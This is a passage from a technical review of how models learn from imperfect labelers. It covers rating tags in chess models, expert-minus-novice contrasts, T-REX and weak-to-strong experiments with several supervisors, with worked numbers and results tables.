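| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

When some answers are right by luck, that is a reason to tag labelers rather than single answers. Someone who guesses on yes/no questions is right half the time, and a quality tag would mark those lucky guesses as good. A source tag groups them with the same person's wrong answers, so it still reflects how often that person is wrong.

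### How much conditioning on success can improve a policy

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out exactly what a policy gains by imitating the attempts that succeeded. Let π₀(a | s) be how often the recorded behavior takes action a in situation s, Q(s, a) the chance of eventual success after that action, and V(s) the average chance of success in that situation. By the same use of Bayes' theorem as for a quality tag set to "good", the new policy is

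π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s).

Each action becomes more common in proportion to its success rate, Q. For a single decision, the relative gain in the average success rate, V, is the variance of Q divided by V². If two actions are equally common and succeed 20% and 80% of the time, the average rises from 50% to 68%. If they succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, it rises from 50% to only 50.005%, although always choosing the better action would give 50.5%.

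Russo proves that the new policy is, to a first approximation, the best one within a certain distance of the recorded behavior. The data determine that limit, and moving toward rarely taken actions reaches it quickly. He also proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the chance of success. He therefore calls it a conservative improvement, which, when it fails, does so by changing the policy too little.

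The guarantee covers only the chance of getting the result the user asks for. In the gambling example, asking for 1 raises the chance of earning 1 from 50% to 83%, but the policy still loses money on average because the lost gambles are so expensive.

Under the formula, an action that never occurs in the recordings still has zero probability after conditioning. If no recording earned the requested return, the formula is undefined because there are no successes to condition on. A policy's response to such a request depends on how its network generalizes, which Russo's theorems don't cover. The theorems support asking for the best results seen, but they neither support nor rule out asking for better ones.

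A request can be too ambitious even when it falls within the range of the data. Russo describes a choice among 100 options that pay between 0 and 1. One reliably pays about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 and often pay close to 0 or close to 1. If any payment above 0.9 counts as a success, the reliable option succeeds 58% of the time and a volatile option from the middle of his range succeeds 20%. If the threshold is 0.99, the rates are 1.5% and 6.4%. Raising the threshold therefore improves the policy at first and then makes it favor the volatile options. A developer who kept only the most highly rated answers could make the same mistake, for example by favoring labelers who take bold positions over those who are consistently nearly right.

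### Chess ratings as tags

A chess rating depends on many games, so luck mostly averages out. In the Elo system, a player who scores 75% against a group of opponents is performing about 193 points above their average rating. Beginners are rated around 500 and the top professionals around 3000.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie to predict human moves in 91 million fast games from the website Lichess. A separate tag for each rating would have had few training examples, and nothing would have told the model that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. Allie instead learns one vector for a rating of 500 and another for a rating of 3000, and blends the two for everyone else. The vector for a player rated k is

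e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500.

A player rated 1500 is represented by 60% of the weak vector plus 40% of the strong one, and a player rated 2500 by 20% and 80%. Each game starts with two such mixtures, one for each player, so every game helps to train both the weak and strong vectors.

The researchers then had versions of Allie play on Lichess with the tag set to the opponent's rating. If strength followed the tag exactly, Allie would match its opponents' level at every rating. The table shows each version's estimated rating against weak and strong opponents, and the average gap between its performance and its opponents' ratings across the whole range.

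| Version | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag alone | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Tag and a fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Tag and search that varies with the position | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

With the tag alone, Allie was a fairly even match for players rated up to about 2100. Above that its strength nearly stopped rising, and it scored only 11.1% against players rated over 2400. So Allie played well below the requested rating, even for ratings that were common in the training data. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues observed that Allie lost pieces in ways that strong players don't. Strong players calculate many of their moves, which a network that predicts a move in one pass can't do.

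Search supplied some of the skill that Allie lacked with the tag alone. Allie tried out possible continuations and judged them by its own predictions of who would win, learned from the results of human games. The best version searched longer in positions where it predicted that a human would think longer. A student asked to answer like a labeler who spent an hour on a question may have the same problem as Allie without search. It may have learned what such a labeler is like but be unable to do an hour's reasoning in one step.

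Maia-3, a newer model presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), uses the same kind of blend on a scale from 0 to 5000. The paper describes the upper end as "engine-level", far above any human. But Maia-3 learned from human games, so its training doesn't connect the upper end with how chess engines play. A player rated 3000 gets 40% of the weak vector and 60% of the strong one, and training adjusts the strong vector only to make blends like this predict human moves.

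Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted the human's move 57.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for Allie with search. The improvement was largest for very strong players. Maia-3 doesn't use search, so a better network can make up for some of the missing calculation. However, predicting more of a strong player's moves doesn't guarantee playing as well as that player, because a single blunder can lose a game.

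ChessGPT (2023), a language model trained on chess games, books and commentary, made little use of the rating it was given. Language models may similarly make little use of annotators' ID numbers.

Neither the Allie nor the Maia-3 team appears to have published games with the tag set above the ratings in the training data, though this would be easy to do. For a rating of 3500, Allie's formula gives γ = −0.2, so the tag would be 1.2 times the strong vector minus 0.2 times the weak one. This resembles the expert-minus-novice contrast, and researchers have tried something similar with a direction for skill in a chess model's internal activations. But Allie's results give little reason to expect stronger play, since raising the tag from 2100 to 2500 did not make it much stronger.

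### Getting stronger without a tag

A model may beat the players it learned from even if it never sees their ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models only on games between players below a certain rating, without showing the models any ratings. They then varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model chooses a move other than its most probable one. At a temperature close to zero, it almost always chooses the most probable move.

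With the temperature close to zero, models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed that rating.

The gain comes from an implicit majority vote. The best move can be the most common one even if most players miss it, just as the right digit could be the most common label even when most labels were wrong. In such positions, a model that copies the players' proportions misses the best move as often as they do, but it would find that move every time if it always picked the most common one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that, in an idealized setting where all experts contribute equally, a model can't beat the best of them without lowering the temperature, because its expected score is otherwise the average of theirs. In practice, most of the improvement came from a small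 share of positions, probably the ones where a blunder decides the game.

Voting helps only if people make different mistakes, and the researchers link the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In the running example, B and C make the same mistakes, so lowering the temperature would not help a pooled student match A. In chess too, voting would not remove a mistake that most players make.

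*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this kind of gain skill denoising and distinguishes it from two others. In skill selection, the model follows the expert who knows each subject best. In skill generalization, it combines what several experts know to answer a question that none of them could. Denoising can remove scattered mistakes. In the running example, selection could at best reach the 90 right answers, and only generalization could help with the 10 shared errors.

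Training order can also partly substitute for a tag. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) trained models on recorded human games of StarCraft II, a strategy game. A model trained first on players of widely varying skill and then on the top players won 89% of its games, while one trained only on the top players won 65%. As in the Atari experiments, including the weaker players' games helped. But the model finished its training on real games by top players, so this resembles asking for the best labeler seen rather than an ideal one.

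These gains make it harder to show that a tag has raised a model's skill above what it saw in training. If researchers trained a model like Allie on players rated up to 1300, set the tag to 1500, and found that it played at 1500, they couldn't be sure the tag was responsible, because a model with no tag had already reached about that level at a low temperature. To measure the tag's effect, they would have to compare settings of 1300, 1500 and 1800 in the same model, with the same temperature and amount of search, over enough games against opponents of known strength to detect differences of perhaps 50 points. If the model played better at 1500 than at 1300, and better still at 1800, the improvement would have to come from the tag.

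## Extrapolating by subtracting a weaker labeler from a stronger one

A developer can take the student's predictions for a stronger and a weaker labeler, and push the stronger labeler's prediction further away from the weaker labeler's. This expert-minus-novice contrast uses only tag values the student was trained on, whereas setting a tag beyond its trained range depends on how the student generalizes to the new value. The contrast needs no further training, but the developer has to know which labeler is better.

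### Three cases under the same rule

For a yes/no question, let E be the log-odds of an answer when the student answers as the expert, and N the log-odds when it answers as the novice. The contrast computes

new log-odds = E + α · (E − N),

where α sets how far to go past the expert. The table gives the probability of the true answer in three cases.

| Situation | Novice | Expert | Contrast, α = 0.5 |
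|---|---|---|---|
| The expert has half overcome a mistake | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Both make the same mistake equally strongly | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The expert doubts a right answer | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

If the expert is wrong but less confident in the wrong answer than the novice, the contrast corrects the answer once α passes 0.17. If both are equally wrong, there is no difference to amplify, so no value of α helps. If the expert is right but less confident in the right answer than the novice, the contrast makes the answer wrong once α passes 0.41. The rule therefore helps only when the expert is closer to the truth than the novice on the question being asked, and an expert who is better on average can still be further from the truth on particular questions.

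On a yes/no question, the contrast can change the expert's answer only if the novice gives the same answer more confidently. At α = 0.5, the novice's log-odds must be more than three times the expert's. Where the two disagree, the contrast makes the expert's answer more confident, so in the running example, subtracting B from A can't change A's answer on any of the 35 questions they dispute. It could correct some of the 10 shared errors, but only if A were much less confident than B in the wrong answer. If A were also less confident than B on some of the 55 questions that everyone gets right, the contrast could make those answers wrong.

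With more than two possible answers, the rule becomes

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_E(y | x) · [p_E(y | x) / p_N(y | x)]^α,

and it can choose an answer that neither labeler favors. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio in brackets rises with how much more likely the answer is to come from the expert than from the novice. If the expert is more often right, this favors right answers, but it also favors the expert's vocabulary, length and personal habits.

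### Subtracting one prediction from another

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, subtracted a small language model from a large one in the same family. In one pairing the models had 125 million and 13 billion parameters. At each step, the method scores possible next tokens by

log p_large − log p_small,

which ranks them as the general rule would with a very large α. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so subtracting the small model penalizes faults that the large one has to a lesser degree. In one example, the large model put much of its probability on repeating "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" and only 0.1 on the correct continuation, "1961". The contrast strongly favored "1961".

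Used alone, this score fails in two ways. The large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the small model gave it a far lower one, so it got the highest score. After the letters "unic", both models were about 99% sure that "orn" came next, so the right continuation scored almost zero. Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens that the large model gave at least a tenth of the probability it gave its top choice.

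People who compared texts for coherence preferred this method 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, which is a standard way of picking each token at random from the most likely ones. They judged whether a text stayed on topic and did not assess whether it was true.

Diffusion image generators, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, use a similar subtraction called classifier-free guidance. At each step, one network makes two predictions, one with a description of the desired image and one without, and the generator extrapolates from the prediction without the description past the one with it. This resembles subtracting within a tagged student, except that the tag describes the image instead of a labeler. If the tag named a labeler, subtracting the untagged prediction would make the answers more typical of that labeler, including in the labeler's mistakes.

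Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, argue that part of the benefit comes from the network being worse at its task without a description. To isolate that part, they gave the same description to the main network and to a weaker one, which was smaller and had received a sixteenth of the training. They measured the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The main network scored 2.56 alone, 2.23 with classifier-free guidance, and 1.34 with the weaker network's prediction subtracted at α = 1.1.

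They also tested when subtraction works by deliberately damaging a good network. Switching off a random 5% of its units worsened its score from 2.56 to 4.98, and switching off 10% worsened it to 15.00. Subtracting the more damaged version from the less damaged one brought the score back to 2.55. Adding different amounts of noise to the input gave a similar result. If twice the damage moves the prediction twice as far in the same direction, setting α to 1 should cancel the damage exactly. The best values they found were 1.25 for switching off units and 1.00 for adding noise.

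But subtraction didn't help at any strength when one version had missing units and the other had noisy input. The weaker version has to have the same fault as the stronger one, only worse. For labelers, this suggests that subtracting a careless novice won't correct an expert who is careful but misinformed.

A weaker version that fits this description may be hard to make. Karras and colleagues found that artificially damaging an ordinary network did not produce a useful one, because the damage was of a different kind from the network's real faults. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) later proposed making one during generation by randomly switching off units in the main network.

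In these experiments, the difference between the two predictions mostly reflects how well each network has learned its training data. Extrapolating along this difference should bring the output closer to the data, which is what a developer wants when the data are real photographs. If the data are labels that contain mistakes, a closer fit would reproduce those mistakes more faithfully.

### Subtracting a model from its later self

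Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, applied the rule to the parameters of a language model instead of its predictions. If θ₀ stands for the parameters after fine-tuning on example conversations, and θ₁ for those after further training on preferences, the new parameters are

θ₂ = θ₁ + α · (θ₁ − θ₀).

They justify this by treating θ₁ as a blend of θ₀ and an unknown better model. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) derives the same rule the same way. If the better model's share of the blend is λ, then α = 1/λ − 1, so choosing α = 0.5 means assuming that training has already covered two thirds of the distance from θ₀ to the better model.

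The method improved all 12 open models tested. Their length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4, as judged by another version of GPT-4, rose by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. Without the length adjustment, one model gained 10.1 points instead of 2.4, which suggests that the judge was partly rewarding longer replies.

Zheng and colleagues then trained one model on different shares of the same preference data. The table gives its length-adjusted win rates, in percent.

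| Share of preference data | After training | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 |

Extrapolating from a model trained on 20% of the data beat training on all of it. The gain was much smaller with 40% of the data, where even a small α made the replies far longer. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the 40% model had learned to use length as a sign of quality and that extrapolation amplified this tendency.

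The method also needs a stronger model that was trained from the weaker one. Applying it to two models fine-tuned from different starting points produced a model that no longer worked properly, and applying it to pairs that appeared to have been fine-tuned separately from the same base gave no benefit. A developer who trained one model on a novice's labels and another on an expert's would probably have the same problem. Subtracting the models' predictions instead would at least avoid mixing incompatible parameters.

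A short calculation shows what such an extrapolation can be expected to do. If preference training works ideally, it multiplies the original probability p₀ of each reply by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results, as in the formula for OpenChat's ideal student. Here β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Contrasting the new predictions with the original ones then gives

p_new(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · e^((1 + α) · r(x, y)/β).

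Setting α to 1 has the same effect as halving the penalty. It moves the model twice as far toward outputs that the reward model scores highly, including outputs whose scores are too high. This can help if the original training stopped too early, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

### Using the contrast to train a stronger student

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) used this contrast to produce training data for a stronger student. The replies came from contrastive decoding with two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, one from before preference training and one from after it. A student with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on these replies, then learned in a second stage to prefer them to its own. The table gives average win rates on two chatbot benchmarks.

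| Training of the stronger student | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Replies from the weak model after preference training | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Contrasted replies | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Contrasted replies, then the second stage | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The two middle rows isolate the effect of the contrast, since both students only imitated replies from weak models. The contrast added 12.1 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Llama. Training on contrasted replies also produced a better model than the stronger of the two versions that generated them. The weak Qwen model scored 37.8 after ordinary preference training, but 42.4 after training on its own contrasted replies.

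These gains are in how much a judge prefers the student's replies. On tests with right answers, the fully trained Qwen student did about as well as before, going from 80.4% to 80.2% on grade-school math and from 71.8% to 71.4% on a broad test of knowledge. Ordinary training on a weak model's replies had lowered the math score to 75.3%, so the contrast avoided some harm, but it didn't make the student more knowledgeable.

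The gain shrank as the difference in size between the weak and strong models grew, so it may be small for a student far more capable than its supervisors. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) avoids training the larger model. At each step, it adds the difference between a small image generator's predictions before and after reinforcement learning to a larger generator's prediction.

### A direction for chess skill

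A developer can also subtract one set of a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, from another. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small models to predict the text of 16 million human games without giving them the players' ratings. He averaged a model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted one average from the other. He then added a multiple of the difference, called a skill vector, to the activations while the model played.

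The opponent was the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, rated roughly 1300. Each figure below is the larger model's percentage score over 5,000 games, counting a draw as half a win.

| Start of the game | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 11.9 | 69.6 | 72.3 |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9 | 16.7 | 43.2 |

The large improvement after random moves probably comes from recovering skill the model already had. A model trained to predict human games will predict more weak play if the game so far looks weak, and a probe for player skill classified 99.4% of these openings as low-skill. Adding the vector counteracts this tendency.

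From the standard position, the increase from 69.6% to 72.3% corresponds to only about 23 rating points. That puts the model at roughly 1470, while the games it learned from averaged 1690, although ratings from different sources aren't strictly comparable. So the vector made the model play slightly better, but not better than the players in its data. Karvonen suggests that the model was already playing close to the limit of its ability. Adding a skill vector can bring out moves the network is already able to find, but it doesn't make the network capable of new calculation. The same limit may explain why raising the rating tag eventually stopped helping Allie.

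### Learning a reward from ranked attempts

The clearest examples of models beating the best player in their data come from T-REX, a method introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019). T-REX uses recordings ranked from worst to best to train a network that assigns a reward to each moment, so that better recordings get higher totals. The network is trained on pairs of recordings, with their total rewards compared using the Bradley–Terry formula. A policy then learns by trial and error to earn as much of this reward as possible, without access to the game's real score.

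For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 recordings of partly trained programs, ranked by their real scores. The resulting policy beat the best recording in seven of the games. The table shows some of the results, from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best recording | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |
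| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

In Breakout and Space Invaders, the learned reward also predicted the real scores of attempts that were much better than any in the training data. This is direct evidence that a direction learned from poor play can still lead toward better play. In Hero, the learned direction apparently did not extend to better play. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side clearly won. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted scores poorly, but the policy found a repeatable trick for scoring points that was in none of the recordings.

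Even with imperfect rankings, the policies beat the best recording in five of the eight games. The rankings came from paid workers who watched pairs of recordings and chose the better one. Their majority choices were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worked out a condition that guarantees an improvement over the demonstrator's average. Let J* be the best possible return and J_D the demonstrator's. The condition is

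J* − J_D > d + 2ε / (1 − γ),

where ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, γ is how much each later step counts compared with the one before it, and d measures how far the new policy's behavior is from the best policy's. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator has to fall short of the best possible return by more than 2. The guarantee is therefore harder to obtain with better demonstrators, because they leave less room for errors in the reward.

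The same paper introduced D-REX, which removes the need for rankings. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, then creates weaker versions by adding increasing amounts of random behavior, and assumes that noisier attempts are worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance in complex tasks may not decline steadily as noise increases, and that a fixed learned reward can mislead a policy in situations absent from the demonstrations. Artificial noise also reveals little about a demonstrator's systematic mistakes, because every version copies them.

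Unlike the other methods, T-REX has a policy that acts in a game and observes the results. The policy practiced for 50 million frames and could discover moves that no recording contained. A student that answers medical questions could learn a reward from ranked labelers, but it couldn't try new answers on patients to find out which were good.

### Labelers, models and the missing experiment

None of these experiments subtracts one tagged labeler from another within the same student. The table shows what each one subtracted and the extent of the gains.

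| Method | What it subtracts | Gain over the stronger source |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Two separate language models | More coherent text, truth not tested |
| Classifier-free guidance | One network with and without a description | More realistic images |
| Guidance by a worse version | Two networks trained on the same task | More realistic images |
| Extrapolated parameters | One model before and after preference training | Replies that a judge prefers |
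| Contrastive weak-to-strong training | A weak model before and after preference training | Replies that a judge prefers, no more correct answers |
| Chess skill vector | One model's activations in strong and weak games | Slightly better play, still below the average player in the data |
| T-REX | Nothing directly, but it learns from ranked attempts | Higher scores than the best attempt in seven of eight games |

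The two closest precedents are classifier-free guidance, which uses one network and changes only its tag, and the chess experiment, which contrasts people of different skill. A developer could run the missing test on a student like OpenChat's, which learned from conversations tagged GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, without training it further. The developer would subtract the student's GPT-3.5 prediction from its GPT-4 prediction and check whether the result answered exam questions better than the GPT-4 tag alone.

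### Choosing α without the right answers

In the experiments, researchers set the strength of the contrast using an outside standard that a developer without clean labels doesn't have. Karras and colleagues searched for the value that brought generated images closest to real ones, Zheng and colleagues used a separate reward model to choose from five values between 0.1 and 0.5, and Karvonen reported the settings that won the most games.

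The two labelers' predictions alone can't show whether the contrast will correct an answer or spoil it. Suppose the novice gives an answer a probability of 0.80 and the expert gives it 0.60. Any α above 0.41 reverses that answer, which corrects an error if the answer was wrong and introduces one if it was right. Because the predictions are the same in both cases, no α can correct the wrong answer without also reversing the right one. The contrast improves accuracy only if answers that the novice gives much more confidently than the expert are usually wrong, as they might be with popular myths.

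With three labelers of known rank, a developer could at least test whether the step from the middle labeler to the best continues in the same direction as the step from the weakest to the middle. If the weakest gives an answer a probability of 0.20, the middle one 0.33 and the best 0.45, contrasting the lower two with α = 0.75 predicts the best labeler's probability. If the same α worked across many questions, that would be some evidence for extrapolating past the best labeler, but the next step could still be shorter or go in the wrong direction.

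Too large an α can do more harm than spoiling individual answers. Strong guidance can make images oversaturated and too similar to one another, and too much of the chess skill vector produces illegal moves and random characters. The "NetMessage" example shows how quickly this can happen. The large model gave that token about 37,500 times the small model's probability, so its score under the general rule is

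0.000000003 × 37,500^α.

At α = 1 the score is about 0.0001, which is harmless. At α = 2 it is about 4, while a token on which the models agree can score at most 1. A cut-off like that of Li and colleagues prevents this failure by excluding answers that the expert rates as very unlikely. This may also be why *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, which uses the same kind of cut-off, found that replies stayed good even with a strong contrast. But this kind of cut-off does not protect a right answer that the expert rates as only somewhat unlikely.

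A developer with few clean labels can test the contrast more efficiently by using them on questions where it changes the expert's answer. Finding those questions takes no labels, and on yes/no questions every change either corrects a mistake or creates one. If α = 0.5 changed 40 of 1,000 answers and 30 of the changes were corrections, the contrast would add a net 20 right answers. If only 15 were corrections, it would lose a net 10, and the developer would do better to keep the expert's answers.

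## Weak-to-strong experiments with several supervisors

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small model takes the place of the human labelers and a larger model is the student. The researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how many of the small model's mistakes the student copies. Most of these experiments use one supervisor, but several groups have combined two or more.

### One supervisor at a time

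In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on correct answers, used them to label new questions, and fine-tuned larger models on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger models on correct answers to find the best result each could reach, called the ceiling. All the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family and covered a ten-million-fold range of training computation. The main measure was

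performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 70% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 80% has recovered half the gap between them.

On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the supervisor was closer to them in size. Students that learned to predict which ChatGPT replies people prefer usually recovered about 10%.

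Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor. If the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes/no questions, both can be right on at most 70, so any agreement above 70% must come from shared mistakes. A student that is right on 80 questions and agrees with this supervisor on 85 has copied 17.5 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes on average, corrected the other 12.5, and added 2.5 of its own. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

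Copying also increased during training when the student was much larger than its supervisor. On the language questions, stopping each student at its best point would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point requires correct answers. A change to the loss helped without requiring correct answers, by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

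Another remedy was to train in steps. The weakest model labeled data for a slightly stronger one, which labeled data for the next, and so on up to the largest student. With two models in between, this clearly improved the results on chess, where large gaps between supervisor and student had caused the most trouble. It helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on predicting preferences. Each student in the chain still learned from a single supervisor, so all of its labels would have had the same source tag.

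### Merging the labels before training

The simplest way to use several supervisors is to combine their answers into one label per question. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, did this with versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on yes/no science questions. They trained seven medium-sized versions on different random samples of the data, and combining their answers raised the supervisors' accuracy from 69.4% to 71.4%. Training on the combined labels raised one student's accuracy from 71.7% to 72.7% and a larger student's from 73.0% to 73.8%. When they instead trained each new supervisor to correct the previous ones, the students gained less than a percentage point or got worse.

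Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, had more success with the second approach. They trained up to five copies of a 3-billion-parameter model in turn, each concentrating on the tokens that earlier copies got wrong. The copies then wrote each answer together, choosing every token from a weighted average of their predictions. The weight of a copy was

α = ln((1 − ε) / ε) − ln((1 − ε₀) / ε₀),

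where ε is its error rate on the training tokens, with difficult tokens counted more heavily, and ε₀ is the model's error rate before fine-tuning. If ε₀ is 60%, a copy with an error rate of 40% gets a weight of 0.81 and one with 50% gets 0.41. A copy that is no better than the original model gets no weight.

The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter student in percent. For the harder questions, the supervisors had learned only from easier ones.

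| Test questions | Labels from one supervisor | Combined labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science exams | 56.7 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Cause and effect | 85.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| Math | 62.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 |
| Harder science exams | 45.4 | 46.7 | 51.2 |
| Harder cause and effect | 83.3 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Harder math | 55.9 | 59.7 | 60.9 |

The students in the first two columns also trained on the correct answers used to train the supervisors. A student trained only on those answers scored 56.0, 83.5 and 62.9 on the first three rows. The single supervisor's labels therefore added at most 1.5 points, while the combined labels added between 2.1 and 4.6.

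In both studies the student saw only the merged label, so it couldn't learn how the supervisors differ. A developer who later found that one supervisor was better would have to train the student again.

Agreement between supervisors can also determine which labels to keep. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge each step of an argument about whether suppressing one gene changes the activity of another. A language model labeled the steps three times with different background information, and other labels came from how often a continuation of the argument reached the known final answer. After a majority vote, the researchers sorted the steps by whether the labelers agreed on the step itself and on the 20 most similar steps. They took training examples evenly across the groups and could leave out labels from the less reliable ones. They report competitive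 performance with fewer labels. But in the running example, A, B and C agree on the 10 questions that they all get wrong, so this kind of filter would rate those labels among the most reliable.

### Training on every supervisor's label

In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept the labels separate. Five models, each with about one billion parameters, labeled the same examples, and a student with about seven billion parameters learned from all five labels. The basic version is a pooled student whose loss is a weighted sum over the supervisors, with hand-set weights.

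In the Bayesian version, the student predicts an amount of evidence αₖ for each answer k instead of a probability. The probability of answer k is αₖ divided by the total evidence. Evidence of 20 for yes and 10 for no gives yes the same probability as evidence of 2 and 1, but represents much more certainty. The loss combines the ordinary loss for these probabilities with a penalty on evidence for answers that the label contradicts, so the student should become less certain where its supervisors conflict.

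The table shows results with the confidence loss, as percentages averaged over three runs. The first task was answering yes/no science questions. The second was picking out details, such as a restaurant's name, from requests to a home assistant, and was scored with a version of F1.

| Supervisor | Science: supervisor | Science: student | Requests: supervisor | Requests: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
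| GPT-2 Large | 71.7 | 82.8 | 66.0 | 67.3 |
| OPT | 69.9 | 84.1 | 66.5 | 69.6 |
| Pythia | 68.5 | 79.3 | 68.0 | 69.1 |
| BLOOM | 72.9 | 84.3 | 65.1 | 68.4 |
| TinyLlama | 73.1 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 65.8 |
| All five, basic version | – | 85.3 | – | 69.4 |
| All five, Bayesian version | – | 86.6 | – | 72.1 |
| Correct labels | – | 89.8 | – | 74.8 |

On science questions, the Bayesian student beat the best single-supervisor student by 2.3 points. Without the confidence loss, five supervisors were no better than the best one (83.1% against 83.2%). The gain therefore seems to depend on weighing the student's own knowledge against the labels. Using Fu and colleagues' method to estimate the supervisors' accuracies from their agreement did about as well as the basic version.

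Adding supervisors sometimes lowered the student's score. When the supervisors jointly chose one answer for each request, the student scored 70.4 with three supervisors and 67.5 with five. With only the first three supervisors in the table, the basic version scored 83.1% on science questions, below the 84.1% of a student trained on OPT's labels alone.

The supervisors' mistakes overlap more than independent mistakes would, although Cui and colleagues consider them complementary because any two supervisors agreed on only about 75% of the science questions. If two supervisors are each right 71% of the time and err independently, and equally often whether the correct answer is yes or no, they should agree on about 59% of questions. At 75% agreement, when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 57% of the time.

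The student in these experiments sees how its supervisors disagree, but not which supervisor gave each label. If four supervisors give one answer and the fifth gives another, the student can't learn that the fifth is usually right on that subject.

### Sending each question to a specialist

Choosing one supervisor per question is closer to the purpose of a source tag. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) trained weak image classifiers that each specialized in part of ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 categories. They started with one generalist for all categories, then used two specialists with 500 categories each, then four with 250 and eight with 125. The supervisors used features from AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and the student used features from DINOv2, a much stronger recent network.

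The student first learned from the generalist. The method then chose, for each image, the specialist whose answer was closest to the student's, and retrained the student on the chosen labels. It repeated this with narrower specialties. Like expectation-maximization, it alternates between estimating the right answers and choosing which specialist to use. It also discarded labels that were too far from the predictions of students trained on one specialty.

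When the best specialist was always chosen, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the supervisors' combined accuracy by more than five points. Choosing specialists by their closeness to the student achieved about two thirds of that gain. With eight specialists and the discarding step, the student's performance gap recovered was more than 15% higher than with the generalist alone. On a second collection, with six specialists for styles such as sketches and paintings, the improvement was 14% to 17%.

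Liu and Alahi compared their method with the generalist, not with the best specialist. That is reasonable for ImageNet, where a specialist in 125 categories can't label most images correctly. In the second collection, where the specialists covered different styles, the best one might have been a stronger baseline than the generalist.

A poor first guess by the student leads to a poor choice of specialist. In the running example, a student that began by following the majority would always choose B or C and stay at 65 right answers, as with expectation-maximization. Liu and Alahi's student could do better because it had useful features before it saw any labels. The student received no source tag, because the method used the supervisors' identities only to pick the labels.

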